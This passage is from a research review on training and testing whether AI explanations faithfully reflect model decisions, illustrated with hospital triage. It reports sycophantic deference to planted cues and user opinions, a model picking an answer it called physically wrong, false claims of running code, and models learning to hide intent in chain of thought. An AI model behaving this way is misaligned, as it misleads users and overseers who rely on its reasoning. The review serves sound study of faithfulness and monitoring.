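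influence of a word = P(prediction | full text) − P(prediction | text without the word)

The word that most influenced the prediction became the explanation. For a model that rated "I hate waking up early" as negative, that word might be "hate". Each explanation took one of three forms: the word itself, the text with the word blanked out, or the text with the word replaced to reverse the prediction, as in "I love waking up early".

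They fine-tuned two versions of Tulu-2 on 50,000 constructed explanations, mixed with 10,000 of the model's original training examples to limit forgetting. An explanation passed as faithful if changing the text in the way it indicated changed the model's prediction. These are the pass rates for the larger version, before and after training:

| Form of explanation | Sentiment of tweets | Whether one sentence implies another | Topic of headlines |
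|---|---|---|---|
| Most important word | 14.0% → 25.5% | 17.7% → 29.9% | 18.5% → 28.1% |
| Text with a blank | 11.0% → 20.4% | 31.7% → 30.6% | 14.9% → 26.5% |
| Text with a replacement | 30.3% → 59.5% | 24.3% → 19.2% | 4.9% → 41.7% |

The 25.5% in the first row is close to the highest score possible, which is roughly the 30.4% that the constructed explanations for the larger model's tweets achieved. With two possible sentiments, the most influential word will reverse the prediction if any single word can, so other explanations could not do much better.

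Some of the other gains are harder to interpret. Doi and colleagues excluded explanations that broke the format rules, which the untrained models' explanations often did. For tweets with a replacement word, the larger model's score covers 1,072 explanations before training and 4,516 afterwards, out of about 5,000. Training on single words also cut the model's accuracy at classifying headlines from 81.5% to 59.7%, although the researchers report no significant drop in performance. A less certain classifier might change its prediction more easily when a word is removed, which would raise the pass rate without improving the explanations.

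Of the three forms of explanation, naming words generalised best. After training on single words, the larger model's pass rate for tweets rose from 23.4% to 43.5% when it could list as many words as it liked. Training on tweets also raised its pass rate by 7.2 points on sentence pairs and 4.4 points on headlines. The other two forms didn't transfer reliably to new tasks. Gains carried over from one form to another on the same task, but some of that evidence is limited. When the model trained to name words had to blank them out instead, only 175 of its explanations for tweets followed the format.

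Neither study tested orderings or operators. To apply the methods to a ranked list, designers would have to decide which changes count. The ambulance might move A from ninth place to eighth, or reduce B's lead without changing the order. Both studies also used small models. Siegel and colleagues found, across 75 models, that larger ones gave more faithful explanations to begin with, so training might improve them less or affect them differently.

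### Factors that act together

Changing one thing at a time can miss a cause when another cause would have produced the same effect. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) gives the example of two children who throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment. Either rock alone would have broken it, so removing just one makes no difference, and someone who tested each rock separately would conclude that neither broke the bottle.

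In the earlier triage example, the predicted risk of critical care was 4% with neither low oxygen nor a fast pulse, and above 5% with either one. Suppose the cutoff for a higher urgency level is 5%. If a patient has both signs, removing either one leaves the level unchanged. The model would therefore earn full rewards for mentioning neither, although removing both would drop the patient a level.

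This seems to matter in practice. For about two-thirds of the tweets, no single word could reverse the predicted sentiment, perhaps because several words were each enough to support it.

Other influences exist only in combination. *SPEX* (2025) points out that methods which score words separately credit "never" and "fails" with positive sentiment, when only the combination "never fails" is positive.

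Mueller, writing mainly about components inside a network, says that the causes in language models usually add up, so each has some measurable effect by itself. *ProxySPEX* (2025) also found that when features act jointly, smaller groups of them usually have effects too. Single insertions should therefore reveal many of the factors. But the reward depends only on whether the decision changes. A measure based on probabilities would include the rise in risk from 10% to 20% when the fast pulse was added to low oxygen, even though the level stayed the same.

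Designers could also insert phrases in pairs. A record with ten details has 45 pairs, which is manageable, but more than a thousand possible combinations.

Luo and colleagues avoid the search by asking the model for a decision and an explanation, having a second model delete every detail the explanation didn't credit, and then asking the first model again. Their method returns the new decision, which the deleted details can't have influenced, separately or together. They tested it on questions where a planted hint had changed the answer. The correlation between how much each part of the question affected the answer and how often the explanation credited it rose from 0.27 to 0.87 for one model and from 0.34 to 0.92 for another.

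This method would suit details that ought to be irrelevant, such as a job candidate's gender, but it could be dangerous in triage. If the explanation for putting A first failed to credit B's low blood pressure, the method would delete that reading and rank the patients without it. A safer variation, which nobody has tested, would keep the original records and use the second ranking only as a check. If deleting the uncredited details reversed the order, the system could warn the nurse that its stated reasons didn't account for A's place.

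## Training explanations that predict a model's other decisions

A nurse who reads an explanation that mentions the ambulance learns that it affected the decision, but not what the system would do if A's heart tracing returned to normal. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, train models to write reasoning that helps a reader predict what the model would do in changed cases like this. A second model reads the first model's reasoning and predicts its answer to a changed question. The reward depends on whether that prediction is right, whereas Cheah and colleagues rewarded explanations for mentioning a phrase only if the phrase had changed the decision.

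The training applies to the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers, whereas Cheah and colleagues' models wrote their explanations after deciding.

### Five steps

1. The researchers prepare two versions of a question. In one setting, they plant a cue in the original, such as a professor's opinion or a fake answer key, and the changed question is the same question without the cue. In the other, a language model writes a related question, for example by replacing "most" with "least".
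2. The model in training reasons about both versions and answers them.
3. A second model, the predictor, reads the original question, the reasoning and the answer, then predicts the answer to the changed question. It also makes a prediction without seeing the reasoning.
4. If the reasoning led to a wrong prediction, an untrained copy of the first model rewrites it, for example to admit that the professor's opinion decided the answer. The copy makes up to ten attempts, stopping when the predictor gets the answer right.
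5. Training makes the model more likely to produce the reasoning that worked and less likely to produce the reasoning that misled the predictor. The researchers repeat steps 2 to 5 for up to six rounds.

The prediction made from the answer alone is the baseline. The cues used in training changed the answers of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to about 35% of general exam questions. A predictor could therefore ignore the reasoning, always guess that removing the cue would change nothing, and be right about 65% of the time. To give credit for what the reasoning adds, the reward takes both predictions into account:

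| | Wrong from the answer alone | Right from the answer alone |
|---|---|---|
| Right after reading the reasoning | 5 | 1 |
| Wrong after reading the reasoning | −1 | −5 |

A model can usually earn the reward of 5 only when a cue has changed its answer, so the reward encourages the model to follow cues as well as to admit following them. Hase and Potts chose 5 because it kept the influence of cues roughly constant in large models, while higher values could increase that influence. With a badly chosen reward, a triage system might learn to defer to a colleague's opinion more often because deferring and then admitting it earns a higher reward.

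### Planted cues and ordinary changes

Hase and Potts trained gpt-oss-120b and three Qwen3 models, the largest with 235 billion parameters. The questions covered logical entailment, ethics, law and general academic knowledge. Each question had two possible answers, just as two patients can be ranked in two possible orders.

With planted cues, the predictor's accuracy rose by about 35 percentage points. On the entailment questions, it recognised 87% of the answers that a cue had changed, up from 12% before training, and wrongly attributed only 3% of the others to the cue. The improvement extended to cues absent from training. A smaller model trained on general exam questions also improved on medical exam questions. Training usually lowered the models' accuracy on the questions themselves by one or two points.

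On the more general changed questions, the predictor's accuracy rose by only about two points, and better reasoning wasn't always the cause. Before training, reading the reasoning added 1.5 points to the predictor's accuracy on both entailment and justice questions. After training, it added 2.4 points on entailment and 3 on justice. On law and everyday ethics, the model's answers became easier to predict even without the reasoning. On general academic questions, training brought no improvement.

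*Would this change your answer?* cites the difference between 35 points and two as evidence that tests with planted cues may overstate how well a method works in general. Another experiment by Hase and Potts suggests that the difference may arise because a model can't tell what to explain when it doesn't know which detail will change. They put the cue in the changed question instead of the original, so the model had to explain in advance how it would respond to a cue it couldn't see. The model guessed, and might discuss a fake answer key when the changed question contained a professor's opinion.

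### Why rewriting was faster

Reinforcement learning can reward only what a model happens to write. If a model never mentions the professor in eight attempts, training can discourage all eight but has no good example to encourage until rewriting supplies one.

Hase and Potts compared the two approaches on general exam questions with planted cues. Their score combined the shares of influenced and uninfluenced answers that the predictor correctly identified. With rewriting, the model reached 78% in two hours, while reinforcement learning alone took more than ten. Rewriting also did better on unfamiliar cues (81% against about 67%) and left the reasoning about as long as before. Reinforcement learning lengthened it from 137 words to 187, and the extra reading would matter to a nurse with patients waiting.

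The advantage depends on being able to write a good example. Nearly all rewrites succeeded with planted cues, because the rewriter knew which cue to mention. With more general changes to the questions, the success rate levelled off at 70 to 80% even after ten attempts, so the researchers also sampled 16 pieces of reasoning per question and trained on the ones that worked.

### Reasons that count against a patient

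The method largely failed when the cue argued against an answer, for example when a professor said a certain choice was wrong. Training raised the combined score from 34% to 72% for cues in favour of an answer, but only from 53% to 57% for cues against one. The model learned the training examples perfectly but did little better on new questions. Hase and Potts connect this to earlier evidence that language models handle negation badly.

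This matters for patients at the bottom of a ranked list. Suppose a colleague's note in B's record reads "not a heart problem", and the note moves B from third place to fifteenth. The nurse needs to know about the note because B may now wait for hours, but a model trained this way might cite B's steady pulse and leave the note out. Describing A's worrying signs wouldn't help either, because the note in B's own record caused the low ranking.

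The experiment used only four such cues, all opinions or labels, so it doesn't show whether models would also omit ordinary findings that count against urgency, such as a normal heart tracing.

### What explanations reveal without this training

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* used prediction to test 18 existing models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3. In one task, a model read a patient's short record and judged whether the patient had heart disease. Five other language models then predicted its judgment of another patient whose record differed in only one or two details. If two patients differ only in age and the model judges them differently, a faithful explanation should have mentioned age.

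The researchers measured how much of the possible improvement an explanation delivered:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 80% to 86%, for example, the gain is 0.06 / 0.20, or 30%. Across 7,000 pairs of questions about health, business and ethics, the gains from the models' explanations ranged from 11% to 37%.

Roughly nine-tenths of this gain remained when the researchers substituted an explanation by a model from a different family that had given the same answer. The other model could only have been giving plausible reasons for that answer, so much of the gain didn't depend on the model explaining itself. For the GPT-5 models, the gain fell from 35.9% to 31.7%, the largest drop among the five families. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite an argument that models have no information about how they reach their answers, so their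 explanations are unlikely to be real introspection. The small but consistent advantage of self-explanations is evidence against the strongest version of that view.

Some explanations were misleading. In 6% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car drive on and kill four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it preferred not to take active measures. But it swerved when the researchers swapped the men and women.

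Explanations may help people less than they help language models. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked 28 people to predict GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions, first without its explanations and then with them. Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, which could be due to chance, while confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Language models making the same kind of predictions gained far more, and their predictions matched the people's only about 60% of the time. Hase and Potts trained their models to inform another language model, so their results may not carry over to nurses.

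### A separate role for answering questions

A newer method trains the model to answer questions about itself without changing how it explains its answers. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) adds a role called the observer to Qwen3.6-27B. The observer uses the same network as the assistant that talks to users, but training rewards the observer only for being right about the assistant. For some training questions, the observer has to predict how the assistant would respond to an edited prompt, and the researchers get the correct answer by making the edit and seeing how the assistant responds.

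They then tested whether the observer could detect behaviour such as giving in to a user's opinion or falsely claiming to have run code. Given one case with the behaviour and one without, it rated the case with the behaviour as more suspicious about 91% of the time. Asking the assistant directly gave 78%, and applying the same training to the assistant gave 88%. Two larger models trained on the same data scored only 68% and 65%, so sharing a network with the assistant seems to matter.

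In triage, an observer might tell the nurse whether a colleague's opinion had swayed the ranking. But none of the tests included rankings, and the one on cheating in programming tasks had only 40 cases.

### Predicting the order of two patients

To apply the prediction test to an ordering, a hospital could show nurses the reasons for putting A before B, then ask what the system would do if A improved. In the weighted-sum example, A leads by 5.7 to 4.5 and A's heart tracing scores 8. Three possible changes are:

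| Change | A's total | B's total | First |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's tracing score falls to 6 | 4.7 | 4.5 | A |
| A's tracing score falls to 5 | 4.2 | 4.5 | B |
| A's tracing score falls to 6 and B's blood pressure score rises from 7 to 8 | 4.7 | 4.8 | B |

The persuasive justification given earlier, that A's tracing is alarming and B can safely wait, doesn't help the nurse tell the first change from the second. The more checkable justification, that B would go first if A's tracing scored below 5.6, is enough to predict the order after either change. But it could mislead the nurse about the third change, because A's score of 6 is above 5.6 and the justification doesn't include the weight on blood pressure. An explanation can therefore pass the test for single changes and fail when two patients change at once, as they do in a waiting room.

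The test needs a baseline group of nurses who see the order without the reasons. Half of the changes should reverse the order, as in Cheah and colleagues' tests.

Scoring is easy because the hospital only has to run the system again on the changed records. It doesn't need a panel of senior clinicians to decide which patient should have gone first. But the test can't show whether the system's order was right, because the scoring doesn't compare that order with the correct one.

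### Predictable but wrong

Suppose a system always puts patients who came by ambulance ahead of those who walked in, and gives this as its reason. A nurse could predict its order for every such pair. If the ambulance patient is the sicker one in 70% of them, the other 30% are in the wrong order. The explanation doesn't show which pairs those are, so the nurse has to look at the patients. Another nurse who couldn't predict the system's order might still catch a mistake by noticing that the lower-ranked patient is grey and sweating.

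Knowing how a system decides helps when the reason is obviously bad. Hase and Potts give the example of a physics question in which a planted note marks a wrong answer as correct. Before training, gpt-oss-120b simply stated that the marked answer was correct. After training, it worked out the right answer, remarked that the note's answer "seems wrong physically", and chose the note's answer anyway. A reader of this reasoning can predict what the model would answer without the note, and has reason not to accept the answer it gave.

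Most triage errors would be harder to recognise. A nurse who knows all the weights in the weighted-sum example can predict every priority ordering by arithmetic, but being able to predict them doesn't show whether the weights are right.

Rewarding predictability could make the rankings worse. As the law and everyday ethics questions showed, predictions can improve because the model's answers change. A triage system might become easier to predict by ignoring an unusual combination, such as low oxygen with a fast pulse, that makes a patient much sicker than either sign would suggest. Developers would have to check separately whether the rankings are accurate.

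A hospital could use prediction to catch errors by asking nurses what the system will do with each changed pair and what it should do. A nurse who has read that the pneumonia model treats asthma as a sign of low risk could predict that adding asthma to B's record would move B down, and would know that it shouldn't. Each mismatch between the two answers would point to a possible fault. This procedure is an untested inference from the studies above. The hospital could use the balanced verifiability score to test whether it leads nurses to reject more wrong orders.

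### Training the reasoning that people read

Training a model's visible reasoning could also make it less informative. OpenAI warns that penalising a model for thinking about cheating doesn't stop all cheating and can teach the model to hide its intent. It advises against strong training pressure on the chain of thought until researchers find a way to avoid this. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, similarly advises developers in its *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) not to train reasoning to "look nice", all else equal.

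Hase and Potts instead reward explanations that help predict a model's other decisions. Their method doesn't reward or penalize a model for which evidence it relies on, so a model loses no reward by admitting that it deferred to someone, but can lose reward by hiding it. In one example, a user asks whether eating her husband's last donut was wrong and says she thinks it wasn't. After training, the model reasons that it would normally say yes, then adds, "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective."

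This partly answers OpenAI's concern, which is about penalizing particular thoughts. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) also reports training methods that made reasoning more useful to a monitoring system without leading models to conceal it. So training a model's reasoning doesn't always make it less informative.

However, this protection covers only the changes that developers test. If no changed question alters a patient's race, training doesn't penalize the model for leaving race out of its reasoning. Hase and Potts also didn't combine their method with rewards for correct answers or with rewards for human approval, the mixture that Siegel and colleagues warn about.

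Any damage could be hard to see. OpenAI discovered that automated graders had accidentally been able to read some of its models' reasoning during training, and found that its overall measure of how well the reasoning could be monitored stayed about the same. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* largely accepts OpenAI's conclusion that serious harm was unlikely. But it points out that the graders could have taught a model to stop making one rare kind of admission without changing the overall score. A triage system could similarly explain its decisions about most patients well while leaving out one uncomfortable reason, so a hospital should test sensitive details separately instead of relying on an average.

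Developers could also leave the reasoning alone and train a separate role, as *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* does. That training also made the assistant easier to monitor by other methods. However, the assistant wrote no visible reasoning in those tests, so they don't show whether its reasoning would have stayed informative.
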